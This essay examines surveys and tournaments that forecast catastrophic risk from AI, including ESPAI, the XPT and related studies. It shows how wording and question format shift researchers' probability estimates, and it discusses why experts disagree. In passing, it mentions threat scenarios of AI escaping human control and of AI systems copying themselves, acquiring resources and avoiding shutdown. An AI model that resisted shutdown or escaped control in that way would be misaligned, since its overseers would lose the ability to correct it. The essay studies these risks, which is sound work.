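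A forecaster can also easily choose steps to fit a total. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses four illustrative probabilities to represent the views of well-known people, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01%, and warns readers not to attribute the four values to those people. A chain of steps supports its total only if the forecaster had independent reasons for each step.

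Bates, a health economist, tried to carry the uncertainty about every step through to the result. The essay was an entry in a philanthropic fund's contest for challenges to its views on AI risk. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject for probabilities for steps like Carlsmith's, leaving out the 2070 deadline. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers and repeated this 5,000 times.

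About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while around one in twenty was 50% or higher. Multiplying a chain of probabilities produces this lopsided pattern because one low probability is enough to make the product small. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and later steps can't raise that figure because no probability exceeds one. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gives a headline estimate of 1.6%.

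Bates's headline figure of 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low values much more influence than an ordinary average does. In the example with 1%, 5% and 30%, this method gives 5.8%, although 36 catastrophes in 300 worlds is 12%. The ordinary average of the simulated risks was about 9.7%, six times the headline figure. The computer drew each step's answer independently, so this average equals the product of the average answers for the steps. Including the uncertainty therefore did not lower the average, and the drop to 1.6% came from the choice of summary.

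Some forecasters recommend combining people's opinions with the geometric mean of odds, and Bates's data mix many people's opinions. But if each simulated value stands for a way the world might be, as Bates says, the ordinary average is the fair price for a bet. Bates thinks that the choice of average matters less than the whole distribution and that no single figure can replace that distribution.

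Drawing the answers independently creates another problem, which Bates acknowledges. People who think it is hard to make AI safe probably also think it is hard to contain, so high answers to one question tend to go with high answers to the other. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The average product is 25% if the two probabilities vary independently and 41% if they are always both low or both high. Bates also took the structure of the chain as given. A catastrophe that could happen in several ways would have several chains, and their risks would add up.

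The spread is still useful. Bates compared the answers in simulations with low and high totals to find the step that best distinguished them. For catastrophes caused by AI that escapes human control, the most informative question was whether people could contain a system trying to gain power. Experts and other respondents also disagreed most about this question. Experts thought containment would fail about three times in four, while the others gave roughly even odds.

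## Do answers to logically related questions fit together?

The rules of probability connect the answers to many questions about AI. An event that can happen only if another does cannot be the more probable of the two. Suppose a researcher estimates a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by any route, and a 10% chance that it causes one through loss of control. She should then be willing to pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if loss of control leads to catastrophe, and to sell for 5 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if AI causes a catastrophe in any way. If she does both, she loses $1.05 if AI causes a catastrophe by another route, and 5 cents otherwise. We can therefore tell that at least one of her estimates is wrong before we know what AI will do.

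ESPAI contains several pairs of logically related questions, and some of the 2023 answers do not fit together. For most pairs, different people answered each question, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by giving each respondent a random selection of questions. A gap between two groups' answers therefore doesn't show that any one researcher contradicted herself. But random assignment means the groups should hold much the same opinions on average. With hundreds of people in each group, a large gap must come mostly from differences between the questions.

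### Catastrophe by any route and through loss of control

In 2023, the 1,321 people who answered ESPAI's main question on extinction or disempowerment gave a mean probability of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The 661 who answered the version about loss of control gave a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10%. People can only lose control of advanced AI if AI advances, so the second event is a special case of the first and should not have been given a higher probability.

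Grace and colleagues report standard deviations of 23 and 26 points for the two groups, so the gap of 3.2 points has a standard error of √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured gap and the true one. The gap is 2.7 times its standard error, and if the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a thousand. Respondents who also feared that terrorists or governments would use AI as a weapon should have produced a gap in the opposite direction.

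The 2022 survey had shown the same pattern, with averages of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for any route, but its groups were so small that the gap was only 1.75 standard errors. Combining the two surveys, with more weight on the larger one, gives a gap of about 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors.

The medians exaggerate the problem. Grace and colleagues report that 51.4% of one group gave 10% or more. This must be the group asked the control question, because the other groups had medians of 5%. A bare majority was therefore enough to make its median twice as high as theirs.

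The control question is also hard to read. It begins by asking for the probability of human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and a hurried reader might stop there and estimate the chance of losing control. Another might take the loss of control as given and estimate the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Both probabilities are higher than the one AI Impacts wanted. If one respondent in ten misread the question and answered 32 points too high, that would account for the whole gap. AI Impacts estimated that the typical respondent needed about 16 minutes for the entire survey, so some misreading seems likely.

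Grace and colleagues call the answers to their extinction questions "mostly consistent". This is fair for their main claim, since the median was at least 5% for every version of the question, but the answers can't support finer distinctions. For example, the averages imply that loss of control accounts for about 120% of the danger, which is impossible.

### Why a more detailed catastrophe can seem likelier

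People sometimes rate a special case as more probable than the general case that includes it, even when they understand both descriptions. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

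Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. A diplomatic break is easier to imagine when an invasion leads to it than when it happens for no particular reason.

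ESPAI's two questions differ in a similar way. One is about "future AI advances", which could cause a catastrophe in many ways that a respondent has to think of for herself. The other specifies one of those ways, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A respondent who had not thought of it might find a catastrophe more believable after reading that question.

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, describes this more generally. People assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has support, s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Describing an event in more detail, called unpacking, usually raises its support by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked.

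Suppose a researcher's support is 10 for "AI causes a catastrophe" and 90 for "it does not", so she says 10%. If we instead ask her about a catastrophe through loss of control, misuse, war or some other cause, her support for these might be 6, 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 15. Her answer would then rise to 15/105, or about 14%, although the event is the same. Unpacking "it does not" into several kinds of good and bad future can lower her answer instead. If their combined support is 115 rather than 90, her answer falls to 10/125, or 8%.

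Support theory mainly predicts that people's probabilities for separate routes will add up to more than their probability for all routes together. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge even a single route likelier than all of them together. Either effect may have influenced ESPAI's respondents, but the published figures aren't enough to tell these effects from misreading. AI Impacts could test this by asking separate groups about misuse, war and loss of control. If the average answers added up to far more than the average for all routes, support theory would be a good explanation. If only the loss-of-control question got unusually high answers, its wording would more likely be the cause.

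### "Extremely bad" outcomes and extinction

Almost all respondents (2,704) also answered the older question about the long-run effects of HLMI, in which they assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was the same as the median for extinction or disempowerment by any route, but the average was 9%, compared with 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment.

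Assuming that HLMI will exist should not make catastrophe much less likely. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 9% if HLMI exists, and the overall chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 16.2%. If she counts both of those as extremely bad and is 90% sure that HLMI will arrive, cases with HLMI account for at most 0.9 × 9%, or 8.1 points, of her 16.2%. At least 8.1 points must then come from the 10% chance that HLMI doesn't arrive, so the risk of catastrophe without HLMI would have to be at least 81%. If she gives HLMI only a 50% chance, the risk without it must still be at least 23%, more than twice the risk with it.

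Some researchers may really believe this. HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, including plumbing and surgery, and AI could help someone build a devastating weapon long before machines can do that. If it did, HLMI might never arrive, and the catastrophe would count towards the 16.2% but not towards the 9%. A researcher might also think that people could permanently lose power to AI without being badly off, and so not call that outcome extremely bad. But neither belief seems common enough to explain the whole gap. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents mostly had extinction or severe disempowerment in mind when they called an outcome "extremely bad".

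The question format is a simpler explanation. The HLMI question listed the worst outcome alongside four others, and respondents had to divide exactly 100% among the five. The extinction questions named only the catastrophe. According to support theory, unpacking the alternatives into separate options, as the HLMI question did, lowers the probability people assign to the worst outcome.

The averages for these two questions also moved in opposite directions between 2022 and 2023. The average for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the average for extinction or disempowerment rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. If researchers had become less worried, both should have fallen. The 2022 average for extinction or disempowerment has a standard error of almost two points, so the two averages may have been further apart that year than they seemed. Still, depending on which question it chose, a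 newspaper could have reported in good faith that researchers' fears had dropped by a third or that they had not changed.

A third group of 655 people estimated the risk of extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years. Their average was 14.4%, 1.8 points lower than for the question without a deadline. This is the right direction, since a deadline can only remove possibilities, but the difference is just 1.7 standard errors. Taken literally, the two averages imply that about 89% of the risk is in the next 100 years, which is reasonable for someone who expects HLMI in 2047. However, the answers would have looked much the same if most respondents had ignored the deadline. The median was 5% for both questions, which doesn't show whether respondents took the deadline into account.

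### Checking one person at a time

The same people answered both questions in a pair only when one of the questions was about HLMI's overall effect, since each respondent also got one of the three extinction questions. Grace and colleagues report these answers only as group figures and do not say how many individuals gave extinction a higher probability than extremely bad outcomes.

We can still infer something about individuals from the group averages. The 1,321 people who answered the main extinction question were a random half of the respondents, so their average for extremely bad outcomes must have been close to the overall 9%. Their average for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, about seven points higher. A person's two answers can differ by at most 100 points, so at least 7% of them must have given the higher number to extinction or disempowerment. If no one's answers differed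 by more than 50 points, at least 14% did.

Grace and colleagues published the anonymised responses, so anyone can do the full comparison. If most people gave the same number twice while a minority gave wildly different ones, that would suggest some people misread a question. If nearly everyone's answer moved by a few points, that would suggest the format affected everybody.

The researchers checked individuals for one kind of contradiction. The chance that something happens within 20 years can't be lower than the chance that it happens within ten, yet 196 of the 2,778 participants (about 7%) gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time. Seven of these people gave probabilities that summed to 100%, so they probably thought they had to divide 100% among the periods. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar 2019 survey, which had 12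 such responses among the 310 people who answered its forecasting questions.

Both teams removed these answers before calculating their results. This was sensible, because a probability that falls over time is nearly always a slip and is little evidence of what the person believed. But removing them makes the published forecasts look more coherent than the ones people typed, and the check caught only contradictions within a single question.

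### Every task and every occupation

ESPAI's largest mismatch is between the forecast dates for HLMI, when machines can do every task, and FAOL, when they can do every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it seems FAOL should come no later than HLMI, but its forecast date has always been decades later. The table shows the gap in years between the two average curves at 10% and 50%.

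| Survey | Gap at 10% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11 years | 77 years |
| 2022 | 21 years | 104 years |
| 2023 | 10 years | 69 years |

In the December 2024 survey, the gap at 50% was 56 years. Grace and colleagues call the mismatch surprising and write that they do not know the cause.

One of several suggested explanations is that AI Impacts told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption when they answered the HLMI question, but not when they answered the FAOL question. Some people may therefore have given a late date for FAOL because they feared a war or an economic collapse. The 2023 average curve for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047. The curve for FAOL reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, and a straight line between those points puts it at about 15% in 2047. For the answers to fit, respondents would have to see at least a 70% chance of a disruption that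 stops HLMI from arriving by 2047, because 50% × (1 − 0.7) is 15%. The FAOL curve probably rises faster at first than a straight line, but even at 20% in 2047 the required chance would be 60%, and hardly anyone thinks such a disruption is that likely.

The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures a typical one. If this explains the gap, the later date may be better considered, because HLMI also requires machines to do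 the hardest task.

Respondents' forecasts for individual tasks also suggest that they did not think of HLMI in this way. They expected AI to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 22 years, and HLMI in 24. HLMI requires AI to do every human task, so it should take at least as long as the hardest one, and usually longer, since any of several hard tasks could turn out to be the last. Two years is a short time for AI to master all the remaining tasks. Respondents also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. This later date doesn't contradict their HLMI forecast, because machines could outdo human mathematicians and still fail at a problem that no human has solved.

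Some respondents may have overlooked the definition of FAOL and taken it to mean the point when employers actually replace everyone. Some may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical labour. Under either reading their answers would be consistent, but the published FAOL date would describe a different event from the one defined.

The averaging method makes the gap look larger than it would for a typical pair of researchers. A minority who think that FAOL will take many centuries, or will never happen, can greatly delay when the average curve reaches a given probability. If 40% of respondents thought so, the average curve would reach 50% only once the other 60% were, on average, 83% sure that FAOL had arrived. This would also explain why the gap is only ten years at the 10% point, where this minority has less influence, but even that gap is in the wrong direction.

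Alexander compares these answers to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". Respondents knew the words meant the same thing, but they had no settled opinion, so a friendlier word could sway them. Many of the AI researchers had spent their careers on things like computer vision or robot arms, and may never have considered when machines would do everything.

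### Naming a year or naming a probability

ESPAI asks some people to name the year by which an event reaches a fixed probability, and others to give the probability that it happens by a fixed year (10, 20 or 40 years ahead for HLMI). Each format collects three points on the same curve, so someone who says there is a 50% chance by 2040 should also say 50% when asked about 2040. But in 2023 the people who gave probabilities put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, while the people who named years put it 17 years away.

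Zhang and colleagues also found in 2019 that people who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities, after adjusting for differences such as where respondents had studied. Alexander found a smaller example among the milestones in the 2016 survey. Researchers who named years gave AI an even chance of sorting unfamiliar images into categories by 2020, while those who gave probabilities gave it an even chance by 2026.

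One possible reason is that respondents can easily express doubt that the event will ever happen only when they are asked for a probability. A sceptic can give a 20% chance that it will happen within 40 years, but if asked for the year by which the chance reaches 90%, she has to imagine that it will almost certainly happen, unless she thinks to type "never". Respondents without a firm opinion may also use the dates in the question as a scale, treating 10 years as soon and 40 years as far off, and so give a low probability for the first and a high one for the second, whatever the event.

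Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used the same two formats in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* but found no significant difference in the median forecasts. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the American public when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to feel or perceive things. The formats still produced different answers about later dates. Researchers who gave probabilities put the chance at 70% by 2100, while those who named years gave 2100 as the year when it would reach 90%. In the public sample, the probability for 2100 was 60%, but the year for 90% was 2075. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people who named years could not answer "never", which may have made their dates too early.

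Other changes of wording in ESPAI had no visible effect. AI Impacts asked some respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave others the same question with an extra example, research on reducing bias in AI. The two groups answered almost identically. The median answers on runaway progress also fit together. Respondents gave a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress two years after HLMI and 80% after thirty years. When asked about an argument that progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years, they said it was about as likely as not to be broadly correct, which falls between the other two answers. Question format seems to matter most when people must put a number on a vague sense that something will happen eventually.

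It is unclear whether 17 or 34 years is closer to what researchers would say after careful thought. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares the two formats using simulated forecasters and 1,147 real participants. In the simulation, asking for values at fixed probabilities recovered the forecasting skill built into each simulated forecaster. But a format can identify skilled forecasters and still make everyone's dates too early. Since ESPAI weights the two formats equally, its combined date is a good estimate only if their errors roughly cancel.

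Alexander suspects that some respondents choose a reasonable-sounding number of years from now instead of a date. He cites Platt's Law, a joke that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away, close enough to be interesting but too far off to embarrass the forecaster. If respondents did this, their expected dates would move one year later every year. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median milestone moved three years later, half the shift this would produce. Some tasks may also have proved harder than expected, although AI progressed quickly in those years, which should have made the dates earlier.

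### One in 50 or one in 30 million

The most extreme effect of wording appeared in a public survey of 912 college graduates that Karger and colleagues ran alongside the XPT. They first asked for percentages, as in the main tournament. The median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These answers look sensible beside the tournament participants' answers, and the AI figure falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

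In a follow-up survey with people from the same sample, Karger and colleagues changed the format. Participants saw ten examples of probabilities expressed as odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then filled in X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 2% is 1 in 50, the answers on AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000.

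AI accounted for a similar share of the total extinction risk in both formats, 40% when participants answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. So they seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how dangerous AI is compared with other threats, but almost no idea of how dangerous it is in absolute terms. The answers in either format alone would have looked coherent.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain guesses to stay close to a number people have just seen. In one experiment, people gave higher estimates of the share of United Nations members that are African countries after a wheel of fortune stopped on a high number. Participants may likewise have chosen numbers in the millions after reading about lightning and presidents. Percentages can also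 be an anchor, because in everyday life they nearly always run from 1 to 100, and few people would think to type 0.000003%. A person who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may say 1% in one format and one in a million in the other, and mean the same thing by both.

People can also give too high a percentage because they want to be modest about what they don't know. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't happen, so he says 5%. titotal puts the real figure at about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. Scientists can estimate the risk of an eruption from past ones, but nobody has a similar figure for AI to compare with the graduates' 2%. The example therefore shows that such a mistake is possible, but not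 that the graduates made it.

The follow-up survey also differed from the first in two ways, since it used odds and gave examples of rare events. An experiment with four groups could separate these effects. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in odds, and within each pair, one group would see rare events such as lightning deaths and the other common ones such as dice rolls. If the examples caused most of the difference, researchers could reduce the problem by choosing them more carefully. If odds alone lowered the answers, it would be harder to say which format to trust. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

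AI researchers are probably less easily swayed than the graduates. Grace and colleagues expect expertise and training in mathematics to help, and they argue that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, so further thought would be unlikely to lower the numbers drastically. The evidence for this is mixed. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little. But one table in their appendix shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while another gives the same group a median of 5% for such outcomes. These figures can't both be right, because if 71% answered above 10%, the median must also be above 10%.

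ESPAI's extinction questions can't settle the matter either, because respondents answered all of them in percentages. Their answers to differently worded questions could agree closely and still all be far higher than the answers they would give in odds. If asking for odds lowered the researchers' answers by only a factor of ten, their median of 5% would become 0.5%, a bigger change than any other wording effect in the survey.

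### How large must the error be?

When two groups answer the same question differently only because of its wording, at least one answer must be wrong. Even without knowing the right answer, we know that one of them is off by at least half the gap between them. If the right answer lies between the two, its distances from them add up to the gap, so the larger distance is at least half the gap. If it lies outside them, one of the errors is larger than the whole gap. For probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude, it makes more sense to use ratios, and one answer must then be off by a factor of at least the square root of the ratio between them.

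In the public survey, the two answers differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one of them is wrong by a factor of about 775 or more. The error can be as small as 775 only if the right answer is about 1 in 39,000. If 2% is right, the answer in odds is 600,000 times too low. titotal writes that at least one group must be many orders of magnitude off, but the ratio only guarantees an error of just under three orders of magnitude.

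The same reasoning works when logic requires only that one answer be no larger or no later than another. The table applies it to the 2023 averages and the public survey, assuming respondents understood the questions as intended.

| Questions | Answers | What logic requires | Minimum error in at least one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by any route; through loss of control | 16.2%; 19.4% | Any route at least as likely | 1.6 points |
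| Extremely bad outcome, given HLMI; catastrophe by any route | 9%; 16.2% | Extremely bad outcome at least as likely, if catastrophe is no likelier without HLMI | 3.6 points |
| HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 | FAOL no later | 34.5 years |
| HLMI, naming years; naming probabilities | 17 years; 34 years | Equal | 8.5 years |
| AI extinction, in percentages; in odds | 1 in 50; 1 in 30 million | Equal | Factor of 775 |

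"Wrong" here means different from the credence that the evidence supports, since we may never learn the true chance of extinction. The errors are in the group's typical answer, and some individuals may have answered well. The figure of 1.6 points is also uncertain because, allowing for chance, the true gap between those two averages could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 5.5 points.

Asking more people does not reduce these errors. A large group's average can be accurate even when its members are not, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. But a question that pushes everyone in the same direction shifts the average as much with 3,000 respondents as with 300. The published margins of error for survey averages and medians therefore leave out the effect of wording. Grace and colleagues write that framing effects of this size suggest that even the combined answer to any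 particular question is not an accurate guide.

An error of this kind is a sign of overprecision only if people were more certain of their answers than the error allows. They may not have been for HLMI dates. The 2023 average curve takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 50%, so a researcher with a curve that wide has expressed far more uncertainty than the 8.5-year error in the table. She would be overprecise if she insisted that her median was right to within a few years. The 34.5-year error for HLMI and FAOL is harder to excuse, and anyone who quotes only one of those dates leaves readers unaware of the other.

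People give a probability of extinction without a range, so we can't tell how much error they would have allowed for. Researchers could find out by asking people how far they would expect their answer to move if the question were in another format, and then asking it that way. A graduate who said 2% and expected to stay between 1% and 5% would have been badly overprecise if she later wrote 1 in 30 million. She would have judged her own opinion much more accurately if she had said that 2% was a guess and could easily be a thousand times too high.

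## What does disagreement among confident experts prove?

Different wording can explain why two groups give different answers to a question, but everyone in the XPT read the same question about AI and extinction, with the same background material, and their answers still differed by many orders of magnitude. Those answers can't all be close to the truth. The large gap alone doesn't show that anyone was overconfident, though, because two people can give very different probabilities for one event without either making a mistake.

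### How far apart the answers are

Eighty-eight of the XPT's superforecasters estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly 0%. Much of this spread is hard to see in percentages because about half the estimates fall between zero and the median of 0.38%. On a chart, 0.3% and one in a billion look almost the same, but they differ by a factor of three million.

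The 29 AI specialists gave higher answers. All but two of these answers were spread fairly evenly between about one in a thousand and near certainty. The 15 people who study extinction risk in general agreed most closely, but their answers still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest depends on the two most extreme answers, and some participants were careless. After the tournament, one participant recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. Medians are less sensitive to such errors, but they also differ.

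| AI causes human extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI specialists' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

People usually quote the forecasts for 2100, but the two groups' forecasts differed most, as a ratio, for the near future and least for the whole century. One group put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in a million and the other at one in 5,000, a 200-fold difference. In percentage points, the gap instead grows from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. Both measures are valid, but the ratio better shows how differently the groups saw the next few years.

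ESPAI's answers also vary widely, with a quarter of them at 1% or lower and another quarter at 25% or higher in the latest round. If the evidence the researchers share supports a single credence, at least a quarter of them are wrong by a factor of five or more. If that credence is 5% or lower, the top quarter's answers are at least five times too high, and if it is higher, the bottom quarter's are at least five times too low. This argument resembles Carlini's about ranges that don't overlap and has a similar weakness, since researchers who know different things or read the question differently need not share a single right answer.

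### Four months of paid argument

If people disagree only because they know different things, they should move closer together when they talk. In the XPT, participants barely moved, although they could earn money by persuading one another. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, who revise their probabilities exactly as the rules of probability require. It is less puzzling if they were ordinary people who looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

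Scott Alexander offered a simpler explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). He suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before the tournament, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. If so, the groups failed to converge because they had not really shared what they knew.

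### Eight weeks with 22 people

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with a smaller project on AI alone. The project, described in Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. In the XPT, the sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

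The sceptics began by reading a series of essays that argues for taking AI risk seriously. Everyone then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

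| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end, but the ratio of the two groups' means stayed at about 52. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. This may not have been a response to the sceptics' arguments, since three of the six said they had changed their minds because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned something like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

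Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups hadn't engaged with each other. Participants could summarise the opposing arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence that a thousand hours of discussion would have produced agreement. But nobody has tried a discussion that long, and the concerned group spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics. The result is clearest as evidence against the suspicion that superforecasters are sceptical only because they have never studied the subject.

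### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of catastrophe. They and the organisers collected about 250 ideas. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5.

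The sceptics' forecasts show why it would close so little of the gap. According to Karger, they gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. For these numbers to be consistent, a sceptic's estimate must fall to 0.091% if there is no such finding, because 1% × 1% + 99% × 0.091% = 0.1%. She is therefore 99% sure that her estimate will have changed by less than 0.01 percentage points by 2030.

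The groups agreed on more than is apparent from their headline figures. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that AI would cause something terrible in the next thousand years, though this question covered more than existential catastrophe, including the loss of half the population and a fall in average well-being to below four out of ten.

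Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But timing can't be the whole explanation. If the sceptics spread their 30% evenly over a thousand years, about 2.3 points would fall before 2100, roughly twenty times their estimate for existential catastrophe. Most of that difference must come from the definition of existential catastrophe. The sceptics doubted that AI could easily kill people in remote places, and they put the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 at 1%. The concerned group put it at 32%, so a large gap remains even for an outcome that allows many survivors.

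Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of others. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics doubted could predict the future. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers is sensible if they would change their minds only for good reasons, but it can also keep a whole group from changing its view while each member waits for the others.

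### Field's survey of researchers

The 22 participants knew both sides' arguments, but most AI researchers haven't spent 31 hours on them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether unfamiliarity explains researchers' disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew four AI safety concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements.

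The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, that future AI will have no goals of its own, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to avoid shutdown and acquire resources.

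People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried about AI. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. It is equally plausible that people who are already worried about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

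A small group may also account for much of the pattern. About ten respondents were safety researchers, and their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from one to five, compared with 3.27 among academics. Across the whole sample, the correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing with that statement was −0.23. If the safety researchers differed from the others as much in knowledge as in opinion, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18.

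Field also tested whether reading changes minds by giving each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions hardly moved, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result fits that of the 22 participants, whose opinions also hardly moved after many hours.

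The word "disagreement" can also exaggerate how far apart people are. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent if someone thinks the risk is real but smaller than the strongest warnings suggest.

### How 1% and 25% can both be justified

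Suppose two doctors, Anna and Boris, assess the same 800 patients for a disease. Anna sees only a blood test and Boris sees only a scan. Each tells half the patients that they have a 1% chance of being ill and the other half that they have a 25% chance.

| Anna's forecast | Boris's forecast | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 300 | 2 |
| 1% | 25% | 100 | 2 |
| 25% | 1% | 100 | 2 |
| 25% | 25% | 300 | 98 |

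Anna is perfectly calibrated. She gave 400 patients a 1% chance of being ill, and four of them are. She gave the other 400 a 25% chance, and 100 of them are ill. The same is true of Boris. They disagree by a factor of 25 about 200 patients, yet neither has been overconfident, because each gave the probability that one test supports.

A safety researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% may know how hard it is to control AI systems, while a superforecaster who puts it at 1% may know how rarely predicted disasters happen. We can't tell from two estimates of one event whether either person is more certain than their evidence justifies.

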